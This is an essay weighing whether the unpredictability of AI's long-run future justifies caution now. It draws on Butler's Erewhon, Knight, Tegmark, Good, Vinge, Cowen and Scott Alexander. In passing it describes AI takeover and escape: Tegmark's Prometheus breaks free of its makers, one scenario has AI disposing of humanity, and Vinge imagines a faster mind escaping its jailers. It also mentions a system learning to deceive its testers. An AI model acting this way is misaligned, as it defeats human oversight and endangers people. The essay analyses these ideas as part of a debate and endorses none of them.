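# Why the long-run unpredictability of AI is given as a reason for concern

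## What the argument claims and what is meant by unpredictability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, writing programs or planning a route. The argument from unpredictability is that nobody can say what AI systems will be able to do in 50, 1,000 or 10,000 years, and that this is a reason for concern now. It differs from the many arguments for caution that start from a particular danger, such as a cyberattack or a machine that nobody can switch off. The English writer Samuel Butler raised this worry about the unpredictability of machines in 1863, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether it is justified.

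### The argument in four steps

1. The capabilities of AI systems (what the systems can do, as distinct from what they want or what people use them for) will keep growing.
2. Nobody can say what those capabilities will be after several decades, let alone after millennia.
3. Some of the possibilities are catastrophic and irreversible.
4. Therefore people have reason to be cautious now.

The harm in premise 3 is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The proposed cause is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking.

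Premise 1 is itself a forecast, but it predicts only the general direction of change, so it is compatible with the claim that people can forecast little else. A parent can likewise be sure that a child will grow up without knowing what she will do for a living. Premise 3 is harder to reconcile with premise 2. Someone who knew nothing about future AI could not say that catastrophe was possible, so the argument works only if we know enough to see that a disaster could happen, but too little to rule it out or say when it would happen.

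The disputed step is from the premises to the conclusion. Premises 1 to 3 contain no advice, so drawing advice from them requires a further principle. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes that the greater the possible damage, the less it should take for people to treat a risk seriously. The older, related precautionary principle is that lack of certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay guarding against it. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and precautions. However, that argument covers only ten years, and someone still has to show that the chance is as high as 1%, which a plea of complete ignorance does not do.

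Inferring safety from ignorance needs a supporting principle just as much as inferring danger does. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the title's phrase for the reasoning that because nobody has any idea how things will go, they will go fine. He does not infer danger from ignorance either, and bases his own estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction on his thinking about the question. The economist Robin Hanson suspects that many people who go from ignorance to fear are hardly making an inference at all. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he describes fears that expand to fill the gaps in our knowledge of future AI.

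### Four things that may be unpredictable

People who call the future of AI unpredictable may mean that they cannot tell when a capability will arrive, which capabilities will arrive, what goals the systems will have, or what society will do with them. A person can be sure of one of these and ignorant of another.

Someone may be convinced that human-level AI is coming but have only a rough idea of when. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) reports that about half of the AI experts at a conference in Puerto Rico guessed that it would arrive by 2055. At a follow-up conference two years later, that date had moved eight years earlier, to 2047.

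People can also know an AI's aim without knowing what capabilities it would use to achieve it. In one of the futures Tegmark describes, an AI decides that humanity is a threat or a nuisance and removes it by means that people cannot understand.

People can know how capable an AI is without knowing its goals. In a story in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, an AI called Prometheus earns its makers a fortune and later escapes from them. They have watched it work and have a fair idea of how capable it is, but Tegmark never settles what its ultimate goals are. He attributes the trouble it causes to its competence and to goals that only partly match those of the people around it. He adds that, whatever those goals were, they led it to gather resources and break out.

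People may also understand a machine thoroughly without foreseeing how it will change society. A printer in Gutenberg's day knew what a press could do, but the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) points out in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody at the time had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He says these included the scientific and industrial revolutions and, more arguably, the Wars of Religion.

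The differences matter because evidence about one kind of unpredictability is often weak evidence about another. The history of printing is a good reason to doubt anyone's account of how society will use AI, but it has no bearing on what an AI system might aim at, because printing presses don't have aims. Premise 2 is only about capabilities, while the catastrophes in premise 3 depend at least as much on aims and use. A surprisingly capable system might not be dangerous if it had harmless aims and sensible owners. So a defender of the argument also has to claim that we can't predict AI systems' aims or how society will use them.

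The forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a prediction reaches, also affects which unknowns matter. Whether human-level AI arrives in 2047 or 2055 makes a large difference to someone planning the next thirty years, but the gap is negligible over 10,000 years. Tegmark mentions experts who think human-level AI will not come for hundreds of years, if it comes at all, and even that delay would leave most of the 10,000 years remaining. Over such a span, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the systems are like and who, if anyone, controls them.

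### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Ignorance also comes in degrees. The standard distinction comes from the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for cases with known probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases with unknown ones. An insurer of 100,000 houses faces risk, because it can estimate from past fires roughly how many houses will burn this year, though not which ones. Under uncertainty nobody can make such an estimate, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. Knight had business decisions in mind, but the arrival of superintelligence would be a purer example of uncertainty, since nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built one.

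Knight did not think that unknown odds call for more caution than known ones, at least for a choice taken by itself. He observed that a person facing a single case expresses a guess as a probability, as so many successes in so many trials, and then treats it like any other odds. Whether the uncertainty is measurable therefore makes no difference to how the person acts in that case.

Risk and uncertainty differ in what people can do about them. An insurer can eliminate its risk by pooling it, because losses across enough houses become a steady, predictable cost. Pooling uncertain ventures evens out their results only a little. Still, Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any one gamble as wholly isolated, since other gambles will follow. The only exception he allowed was a decision that puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. An existential catastrophe would be such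 an exception for everybody at once, with no later gamble to win back the loss. This is a reason to give great weight to the size of the loss, but not to assume that unknown odds are bad.

Knight's uncertainty leaves room for people who know perfectly well what might happen and lack only the odds. Over long horizons they often lack more than that. Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, took up the problem for horizons of 25 to 100 years. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

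- the model, that is, how the forces that shape the future act on one another;
- the probabilities of the things that the model leaves open;
- the value of the outcomes, that is, which of them would be better or worse.

The long-run future of AI meets all of these criteria. Researchers disagree about the model, including whether AI would go from below human level to far above it in days or over decades. On probabilities, Tegmark found serious thinkers who regard doom as the default and others who think a wonderful outcome is virtually guaranteed. People who agreed on both might still disagree about whether it would be a tragedy for admirable machines to replace humanity.

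Deep uncertainty in this sense applies to groups as much as to individuals. Forecasters who contradict one another are deeply uncertain as a group, even if each is confident in their own forecast. More study does not always resolve this uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues warn that forces hard to imagine from present experience may dominate the long-term future, and that people alive at the time will shape it through their own decisions.

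### Ten thousand years in twelve scenarios

The fifth chapter of *Life 3.0*, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", is an example of thinking at such a distance. Its horizon is a hundred times the longest that Lempert and colleagues considered. Tegmark admits he has no idea how the race to build human-level AI will unfold, and he describes twelve possible outcomes rather than making a forecast. SuperSummary's study guide to the book groups them into coexistence with superintelligence, its prevention, and human extinction.

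| Group | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and superintelligences share the world, and property rights keep the peace |
| | Benevolent dictator | An AI openly governs by strict rules, and most people approve |
| | Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI looks after human happiness and stays so well hidden that many doubt it is there |
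| | Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions, for good or ill |
| | Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who are miserable in captivity |
| Prevention | Gatekeeper | A superintelligence exists only to stop anyone from building another, and technology stalls |
| | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live without private property on a guaranteed income |
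| | 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research |
| | Reversion | Society gives up modern technology and lives much as the Amish do |
| Extinction | Conquerors | AI takes over and disposes of humanity |
| | Descendants | AIs gradually take humanity's place, and people look on them with a parent's pride |
| | Self-destruction | Humanity destroys itself by other means, such as nuclear war, before superintelligence exists |

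A superintelligence exists in eight of the twelve futures. Even certainty that one was coming would therefore not settle whether to expect a protector, a prisoner or a conqueror, because those futures differ in the AI's goals and in who controls it. The list also contains exceptions to premise 1. The growth of AI capabilities stops or stalls in the gatekeeper, surveillance state, reversion and self-destruction futures.

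Tegmark chose the scenarios to cover a wide range and says that the list is not exhaustive. He assigns them no probabilities, and the fact that three of the twelve end in extinction does not make the chance of extinction one in four. As *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* explains, anyone could lower the share of fatal outcomes in such a list by adding harmless ones, and the items need not be equally likely or equally specific.

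Some of the scenarios could also give way to others. Tegmark asks why, in the libertarian utopia, a balance of power between several superintelligences should last for millennia, and why machines that need nothing from people should keep respecting human property. Even if the machines did respect it, they might gradually persuade people to sell their land, while falling birth rates might lead to human extinction within a few thousand years. So a future that counts as coexistence in the year 3000 might count as extinction in the year 8000. A forecaster looking this far ahead would have to predict both which state comes about and how long it lasts.

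Tegmark wants the list to prompt a discussion of preferences. He thinks people should ask what they want to happen, rather than passively asking what will happen, because they are building AI themselves and can influence the outcome. If a superior alien civilisation were on its way to Earth, they could only wonder about the outcome. He also doubts that people will get what they want without knowing what it is. He therefore asked his readers questions such as whether they want superintelligence to exist and whether humans or machines should be in control. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 people to respond. The exercise makes sense only if choices made now can still affect the very distant future, which a list of scenarios cannot establish.

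### Four positions

Some people hold that not knowing what machines will become, together with the chance of an irreversible disaster, is reason enough for caution. Cowen replies that because nobody can foresee such futures, every specific story about them, including extinction, is unlikely, and that society should go ahead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that forecasters may speculate but object when governments base costly policies on probabilities that nobody can justify to the public. Others deny that unpredictability is the real issue. Some of them think the danger can be predicted. Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people are frightened of the future in general, in which their descendants would come to hold strange values even without AI.

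## The case for caution: nobody can say what machines will become

Samuel Butler made the oldest full statement of the case for caution in June 1863, while living in New Zealand, in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, the *Press*. The letter is mostly about steam engines, and Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints it in full. Butler announced that machines would succeed humanity as rulers of the Earth, called this "simply a question of time", and demanded the destruction of every one of them. He was confident in this forecast and did not plead ignorance about what machines would become.

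When Butler reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he added the worry that people cannot tell what machines will become. The novel's English narrator crosses a mountain range into a country whose people keep their old machines in museums. Centuries earlier, a learned, unnamed professor had persuaded them to give up machinery. The professor sets out this worry in his treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, which the narrator translates.

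### The professor's argument

He argues that the lack of much consciousness in the machines around him does not rule out their having more later, since a mollusc has not much consciousness either. He asks the reader to picture the young Earth as a hot ball with a cooling crust. An onlooker who knew no science would have been wrongly certain that nothing conscious could ever come of it.

On its own, this proves very little. Stones have no consciousness either, and nobody worries about what they may become. The argument needs a difference between machines and stones, and the professor points to how fast machines change. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years and compares this with the progress machines have made in the last thousand. He says that no class of beings has ever advanced so fast, and he sees no prospect of the human intellect keeping pace.

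He then argues that the world may well last another twenty million years, 20,000 times as long as the thousand years that brought machines to their present state. His argument does not require progress to continue at the same rate, though it does require that progress never stops for good. At a hundredth of the old pace, twenty million years would still hold two hundred times the progress of the past thousand.

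Butler declines to say what machines will eventually be like. A new kind of mind might differ from every present kind as much as an animal's differs from a vegetable's, and human experience would not help us conceive of it. He imagines an early plant that could think about the first animals. It would have thought itself very perceptive for guessing that animals would one day become real vegetables. People who picture future machines as a better sort of person may be making the same mistake. Butler accidentally gives an example in his own chapters. He was roughly right about the direction of change but gave most of his attention to the wrong machine, spending pages on the steam engine, with its pulse, its stomach and its prospects over the next hundred thousand years, and only a few lines on machines that do sums.

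The professor therefore concludes that people should check the progress of machines while they still can. He insists that he fears none of the existing machines, only the speed with which they are becoming something else. He would destroy the more advanced ones even though he admits that they are harmless. Because his argument rests on unpredictability, evidence that today's machines are safe would not sway him, but evidence that they had stopped changing should.

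He also has a reason for acting early. He argues that people come to depend on their machines so gradually that the servant becomes the master unnoticed. Already, he claims, humanity would die out within six weeks if it lost every machine, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, so each year of delay makes the check more painful. Students of technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma. As Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a new technology is easy to steer while nobody understands its effects, but by the time they are clear, it is so embedded in society that changing it is difficult and disruptive. The professor would rather act in ignorance than wait for knowledge that comes too late to use. Whether he is right depends partly on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more.

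The professor's argument holds only if the world is too complicated to forecast in detail but regular enough for prevention to work. He is a determinist, who believes the future is hidden only because people know too little about the past and the present. He remarks that nobody would throw water on a burning house without being sure what water does to fire. Similarly, someone who had no idea what machines might do would not know whether smashing them would help.

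The last part, about how far ahead the forecast looks, is the weakest. Some of the professor's opponents agree that machines will overtake humanity, but say this is unlikely to happen within ten thousand years, or even a hundred thousand. They see no reason to be uneasy about something so remote. They add that the change will be too gradual to hurt, and that the machines will need people and so treat them kindly, much as people look after their horses and dogs.

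The professor's only answer is that he has nothing in common with such people. The thought that machines might surpass his race horrifies him as much as the thought that his ancestors of a million years ago were not human. Butler's readers, thirteen years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, had good reason to think those ancestors were not human, and the professor himself had earlier supported his case by saying that man descended from unconscious things. He offers a feeling rather than a reason to care about the far future, so a reader who lacks that feeling can accept everything he says about machines and remain unconcerned.

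### What the Erewhonians paid

The country took the professor's advice and destroyed all machinery that had not been in use for more than 271 years. He had asked for three hundred years and would have preferred five hundred. People settled on 271 after years of arguing over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen used. The law treated any further invention as a case of typhus, one of the worst crimes in a country that punished people for being sick.

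The reform brought misery to the country. Machinists and anti-machinists then fought a civil war for many years, and the narrator hears that it halved the population. The anti-machinists won, using every known advance in warfare and several new weapons they invented during the fighting. Some five hundred years later, the narrator meets a healthy, handsome people who live much as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. The authorities lock him up, and his teacher tells him that the only thing that counts against him is that he owned a watch.

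The professor warned that suddenly withdrawing steam power would be like doubling the population without adding any food, but he thought the suffering worth bearing. Butler gives the reader no way to check whether the professor was right. The Erewhonians never saw the machines they feared, so they cannot tell whether they escaped a catastrophe or ruined themselves over nothing. Anyone who acts on this argument and prevents such machines from being built will be equally unable to tell.

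### Machines as limbs

Only one Erewhonian made a serious attempt at a reply. He wrote that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies, not a separate race. A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocket-book holds part of a man's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. His one serious worry was that machines would make life so easy that weak people would survive and pass on their weakness, until the human body withered away and left only a soul and some machinery. The Erewhonians judged that the professor won the exchange.

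The reply deserves more credit than they gave it. If machines are limbs, nobody needs to ask what they will want, and they are unpredictable only because their owners are. Owners are still a good deal unpredictable, but in a familiar way that people have laws and customs for dealing with. However, a limb moves only when its owner moves it, and the professor had already pointed to engines that burn their own fuel and govern their own speed. The more a machine does unattended, the less it resembles a limb.

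### How much the satire matters

Several reviewers of the satire *Erewhon* thought that its chapters on machines made fun of Charles Darwin. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it for fun, then put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target, he said, was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), and he had kept quiet about this partly because the joke was funnier unexplained. Not every reader has taken him at his word. According to *darwin among the machines*, the critic Lewis Mumford thought that only the call to destroy all machines at the end of the 1863 letter should be read with some skepticism.

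Given his letter to Darwin, nobody can fairly cite Butler as a man who feared machines. Butler said he was parodying the misuse of analogy, and analogies are the weakest part of the professor's case. The professor argues, for instance, that machines have a reproductive system even though people must build them, because red clover has one even though it needs the humble bee. But the professor's claims that machines change fast, that the time ahead is long and that nobody can describe the result do not depend on the clover analogy or on Butler's sincerity. The theory also looks less absurd now than Butler was certain it was.

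### Machines that design machines

In the professor's scheme, machines can improve only as fast as people improve them. The statistician I. J. Good described a machine without this limit in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

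This is the main reason for thinking that AI is harder to predict than other technologies. Nobody foresaw the effects of printing either, but a press could not design its successor, so presses improved only as fast as people could improve them. If Good is right, AI systems will change the pace of their own development, and small errors in estimating that pace will quickly grow into large errors in the forecast. Suppose one forecaster expects each generation of machines to be 10% better than the last, and another expects 20%. After fifty generations, the first expects a 117-fold improvement and the second a 9,100-fold one. A third might think that each gain will be harder to find than the last and that improvement will eventually stop, and we cannot tell from Good's definition which of the three is right.

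The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, went further and argued that human forecasting fails altogether past a certain point. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection allows. People can simulate possible outcomes in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. Vinge called the arrival of such minds the Singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first. They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it within decades.

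Vinge distinguishes a mind that is like ours but faster from one that is better in kind. People can at least reason about the first. He asks his readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do, and says that over some years they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that set them free. But he doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a single human insight. People would be as limited as that dog compared with a machine whose mind was better in kind. This supports the professor's point about the thinking plant with a better reason. Vinge also rejects the view of machines as limbs. He says a machine of the sort Good described would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

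These predictions are uncertain. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century, and it did not. Vinge said that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his prediction could still prove right, but he also conceded that it might never arrive. He reports that at a workshop in 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected that the shortfall might be as much as ten billion. Their estimates of the existing gap could therefore differ by a factor of ten million. If the pessimists were right, Vinge thought, computer hardware might level off before any machine "woke up".

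Vinge also has trouble reconciling premises 2 and 3. He says that human prediction fails beyond the Singularity, yet he thinks the period after it could be "pretty bad" and names human extinction as one possibility. His main evidence is the way people treat animals. That may be reasonable, but it is a forecast by analogy, like Butler's.

Vinge also rejects the Erewhonian remedy of banning machines. He argues that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. *Erewhon* somewhat supports his point, since its anti-machinists invent weapons to win their war against invention. He thinks that people keep some freedom to set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, but he admits that they may not know which push is right. A reader can therefore agree with Vinge that people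 can foresee very little and still think that trying to stop AI is hopeless.

### How far off the physical limits are

The laws of physics might be expected to narrow the possibilities, since no machine can break them. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, has calculated how much computing a lump of matter could ever do. Tegmark reports that his limit lies 33 orders of magnitude, or 10^33 times, beyond the best technology of 2017. The number of doublings needed to cover that distance is

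33 ÷ log₁₀ 2 ≈ 33 ÷ 0.301 ≈ 110.

At one doubling every two years, that takes about 220 years. Tegmark says that computing has become 10^18 times cheaper since his grandmothers were born, which is about 60 doublings. By this measure, nearly two-thirds of the doublings are still to come.

The result does not depend much on the details. In *Our Next Billion Years*, an excerpt from his book, Tegmark gives the limit for a one-kilogram computer as 5 × 10^50 operations a second. He also gives a more practical limit of 5 × 10^40, for a machine that stores one bit on each atom and sends signals between atoms by electromagnetic radiation. The practical limit is ten billion times lower, but computers would reach it only about 66 years sooner. If computing power doubled more slowly, once a decade, the full 110 doublings would take 1,100 years. They would last for 10,000 years only if each took about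 91 years.

Physics rules out very little over the periods in question. Fifty years of doubling every two years would multiply computing power by more than thirty million and still leave it far below Lloyd's limit, the most computing that a given mass can do. Machines could reach that limit well within 1,000 or 10,000 years. This calculation shows only what physics permits, and nobody knows whether the doublings will continue. It also combines two different measures, because the historical trend is in the price of computing, not the amount per unit of mass.

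Tegmark is more optimistic. He thinks the same limits make the long-term future easier to analyse, in some ways, than the short-term one. A civilisation that has reached them can do more only by acquiring more matter, so we can predict something about what it will need. This is a fair objection to the view that ignorance simply grows the further ahead we look. But a computer's maximum speed is a poor guide to what it will do.

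### Ignorance as an amplifier of other risks

Grey and Segerie, who work at the French Center for AI Safety, make a present-day version of the argument that doesn't depend on millions of years or unimaginable minds. They sort the risks of AI into three kinds by cause: people misuse it, it pursues goals that its makers did not intend, or it gradually weakens society as more institutions rely on it. They list unpredictability separately, among the factors that make all of these risks worse, along with competitive races, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of cooperation.

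Unpredictability can make safeguards arrive too late. Grey and Segerie argue that experts have repeatedly underestimated how soon AI systems would pass particular tests, and that companies and governments plan around those estimates. Suppose a government expects that in ten years AI systems will be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and schedules its safeguards for year eight. If the capability arrives in year four, the public goes unprotected for four years, even though people knew about the danger and were working on it. The same delay could leave a company without a way to test for deception in a system that has already learned to deceive.

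The evidence supports this conclusion less well than Grey and Segerie suggest. They describe errors that mostly run in one direction, and planners can correct for a steady bias by moving every date earlier. Real unpredictability would mean errors in both directions. People have also expected too much too soon, as Good did when he forecast an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. The argument still holds, because a government that prepares too early wastes money, while one that prepares too late for an existential catastrophe cannot try again. But this reasoning applies only while preparation requires fairly little sacrifice, which was not the case in Erewhon.

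Unpredictability can only amplify other dangers. If there were no chance of misuse or unintended goals, not knowing when new capabilities would arrive would do no harm. Grey and Segerie therefore have to argue for each of those dangers separately, which they do at length. The professor in *Erewhon* argued for destroying machines without naming any danger in them. Grey and Segerie's argument also supports a milder response than his. It gives a reason to have safeguards ready before they are forecast to be needed, but no reason to destroy existing machines.

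## The case for going ahead: no one can foresee such futures

Like the professor in *Erewhon*, Tyler Cowen argues from our ignorance of the future, but he gives the opposite advice. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023, he argued that society "should take the plunge". The Free Press, an online newspaper, later reprinted the post.

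### Radical agnosticism

Cowen argues from history that the first people to use fire, the printing press or fossil fuels knew little about what would follow. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but that nobody is good at predicting the medium or long term. Some effects of printing were terrible, and he notes that presses later printed the works of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Still, he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press, and that despite the damage fire does, people were right to go ahead with it.

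He concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He grants that extinction could happen but calls it a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, so he declines to argue with the pessimists on their own terms. He is almost as critical of the optimists, and describes nearly all the reactions he sees as ways of coping with a change that people cannot imagine living through.

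Cowen also explains why intelligent people might come to expect disaster. The longer they argue about the far future, the more predictable it seems to them, and the gloomier they get. Destruction is easy to describe, but nobody can see in advance how the many parts of a working society will fit together. In 1450 it would have been easy to imagine a flood of heresy and much harder to imagine a scientific journal. Cowen draws on Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no single mind can hold the knowledge a society runs on, and Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict what people will later discover. If Hayek and Popper are right, our failure to picture a good outcome is only weak evidence against one.

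He is particularly scornful of the "nine-part argument" built on concepts that somebody invented years ago on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. Some arithmetic supports him. If an argument needs nine independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all nine hold is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If each step is 70% likely, the chance falls to about 4%.

But this argument works only if disaster requires all nine steps. If there are instead ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, then each is unlikely, as Cowen says, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Several of his critics said they were worried for this kind of reason. They thought that once machines could outthink people, humanity would lose control one way or another, and that the details hardly mattered. Whether they are right depends on facts about AI, so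 we can't settle it by being agnostic about the future.

Cowen thinks that agnostics should still act. He favours work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He regards this work as an ordinary part of improving a technology.

### The aeroplane

Cowen raises an obvious objection himself. Would you board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land safely?

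He answers that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they decide about AI. Most living Americans, he says, have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and technology never changed radically. AI is ending that technological stability, and he thought that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance. Since people can't avoid the uncertainty, he thinks they should ask whether they will at least gain something from it. AI might give them cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a somewhat longer period of American leadership. If Americans waited, China might build the technology first, and he saw no chance of an international agreement when governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization.

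This argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. People who worry about AI compare going ahead with a safe status quo, and Cowen replies that the status quo is about to become dangerous too. If so, going ahead might be worth the risk. But to choose it, we have to judge that it is the better bet, and someone who cannot foresee the results of going ahead can hardly foresee the results of holding back. Cowen makes this judgment by analogy, expecting AI to turn out well on balance because earlier inventions did, so he is not agnostic about its long-run effects.

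### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution). He said Cowen's case amounted to that fallacy, which is to conclude that something is safe because we don't know what it will do. He wanted to answer a stronger version but had trouble finding one, so he tried three readings of what Cowen might mean. He tested them by imagining that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and that wouldn't reassure them.

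Perhaps Cowen means that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so people need strong evidence before they add AI to the list. Alexander answers that there is no base rate for starships killing everyone, because none has ever come, and none for machines cleverer than people either. Any estimate therefore depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to judge the new one. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one in the human line, and says that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

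Neither past inventions nor the succession of early human species is a good comparison for AI. Earlier inventions did not make plans, and *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*. The fact that no invention has wiped out humanity is also less reassuring than it looks, since nobody would have survived to record an exception. Governments face the same problem of finding a suitable comparison when they want a number on which to base policy.

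Alexander's second reading is that there are perhaps a hundred possible futures and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is about 1%. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, or they might have died long ago and left the ship drifting. Someone good at inventing such stories could get the estimated chance of slaughter below 0.5% without making the ship any safer.

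The last reading is that nobody can prove AI will kill everyone, so the chance is zero until somebody does. Alexander compares this to the early coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan, when doctors found no studies showing that the virus spread between people and told the public to relax, even though no studies showed that it didn't spread. He accepts that a lack of evidence sometimes counts against a claim. Most substances don't cure cancer, so it is reasonable to doubt that an untested one will.

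This third reading is unfair to Cowen, who never put the risk at zero. He called it distant and gave no figure. Alexander's better complaint is that "distant" could mean 33% (his own estimate), 5–10%, or 1%. People would want very different precautions at each level.

### Dividing up the future

The arithmetic of the second reading depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. The principle works for a die because its six faces are alike, so everyone counts the same six possibilities. There is no similarly obvious way to divide the future into possibilities, and the probabilities change depending on how someone chooses to divide it.

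We can assume for simplicity that disaster follows if and only if the builders of the first superintelligence lose control of it. Below, we divide one set of futures in two ways.

| Divided by why nobody builds it | Divided by who loses control of it |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds it, because governments ban it | Nobody builds it |
| Nobody builds it, because it proves too difficult | People build it and keep control |
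| Nobody builds it, for some other reason | A company builds it and loses control |
| People build it and keep control | A government builds it and loses control |
| People build it and lose control | Someone else builds it and loses control |
| Chance of disaster: 1 in 5, or 20% | Chance of disaster: 3 in 5, or 60% |

Both columns cover the same futures, but the first describes the safe ones in more detail and the second the fatal ones. Someone who moves from one column to the other has learned nothing about AI. In Alexander's example, the aliens might want to study us, or their religion might oblige them to give gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, but these possibilities are not equally likely.

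Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but this doesn't support his argument. Enough added detail makes any scenario unlikely, whether it ends well or fatally. "AI kills everyone" covers many specific scenarios, and their combined probability could be 1% or 60% even if each one is unlikely.

Alexander runs into the same problem. He ends by saying that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. But this rule would also give 50% each to the statements that a company will build the first superintelligence, that a government will, and that someone else will. These add up to 150%, though at most one of the statements can be true. The rule works only for a single statement about which we know nothing, not even what the alternatives are. His estimate of 33% does not depend on it.

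Some of Cowen's other critics argued that agnosticism counts against him. If we really know nothing, they said, we should consider all the ways in which matter could be arranged, and nearly all of them contain nothing that people value. But this again relies on counting possibilities, divided in a way that makes disaster look likely. Nearly all arrangements of aluminium and wire would fail to fly, yet most aeroplanes fly because engineers don't arrange the parts at random. The dispute is over how far people will be able to choose what AI systems are like.

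Alexander is right that ignorance does not imply safety, but neither does it imply danger. Ignorance may even inflate people's estimates. bgarfinkel, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry more about risks that are harder to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to give a possible threat to human survival roughly a 10% chance on first hearing of it. If nobody can analyse the risk, people might keep that estimate indefinitely because they have no grounds for changing it.

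### Whether anyone can stand still

Alexander does not address Cowen's answer to the aeroplane objection, and comes closest in a joke. Cowen had written that Americans designed or tolerated a decentralised society so that it could take such plunges. Alexander replies that they designed it for "excellence at strangling innovation", and that its obstructionists and overactive regulators may at last have found a problem that only they can solve.

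Other critics did answer the claim. They agreed that AI would keep advancing and could not be halted permanently. But they said that a passenger who must fly some day can spend the time until then making aircraft safer. Cowen's argument rules out a permanent halt but not a delay, although delay has drawbacks of its own. These critics also doubted that they had been living outside history. Within their lifetimes people had gone from using rotary telephones to spending most of the day online, and in March 2020 the pandemic had transformed ordinary life within weeks.

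Their best point concerned China. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct if America builds superintelligence quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it first. If those were the only options, America should race, but the chance of extinction would still be 50%. So Cowen could be right that nobody can stand still, and right about what to do, without having given any reason to think extinction is unlikely.

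He has kept to the claim. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", he accepted that governments would be tempted to slow AI but argued against it because America's enemies would not do the same. In another Free Press column that summer, he gave his answer to a friend who had asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance: "Not much." He allowed that AI companies might go bankrupt, but pointed out that Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. That is a good reason to think a financial crash would not stop AI, but it has little bearing on whether governments and companies could slow it on purpose.

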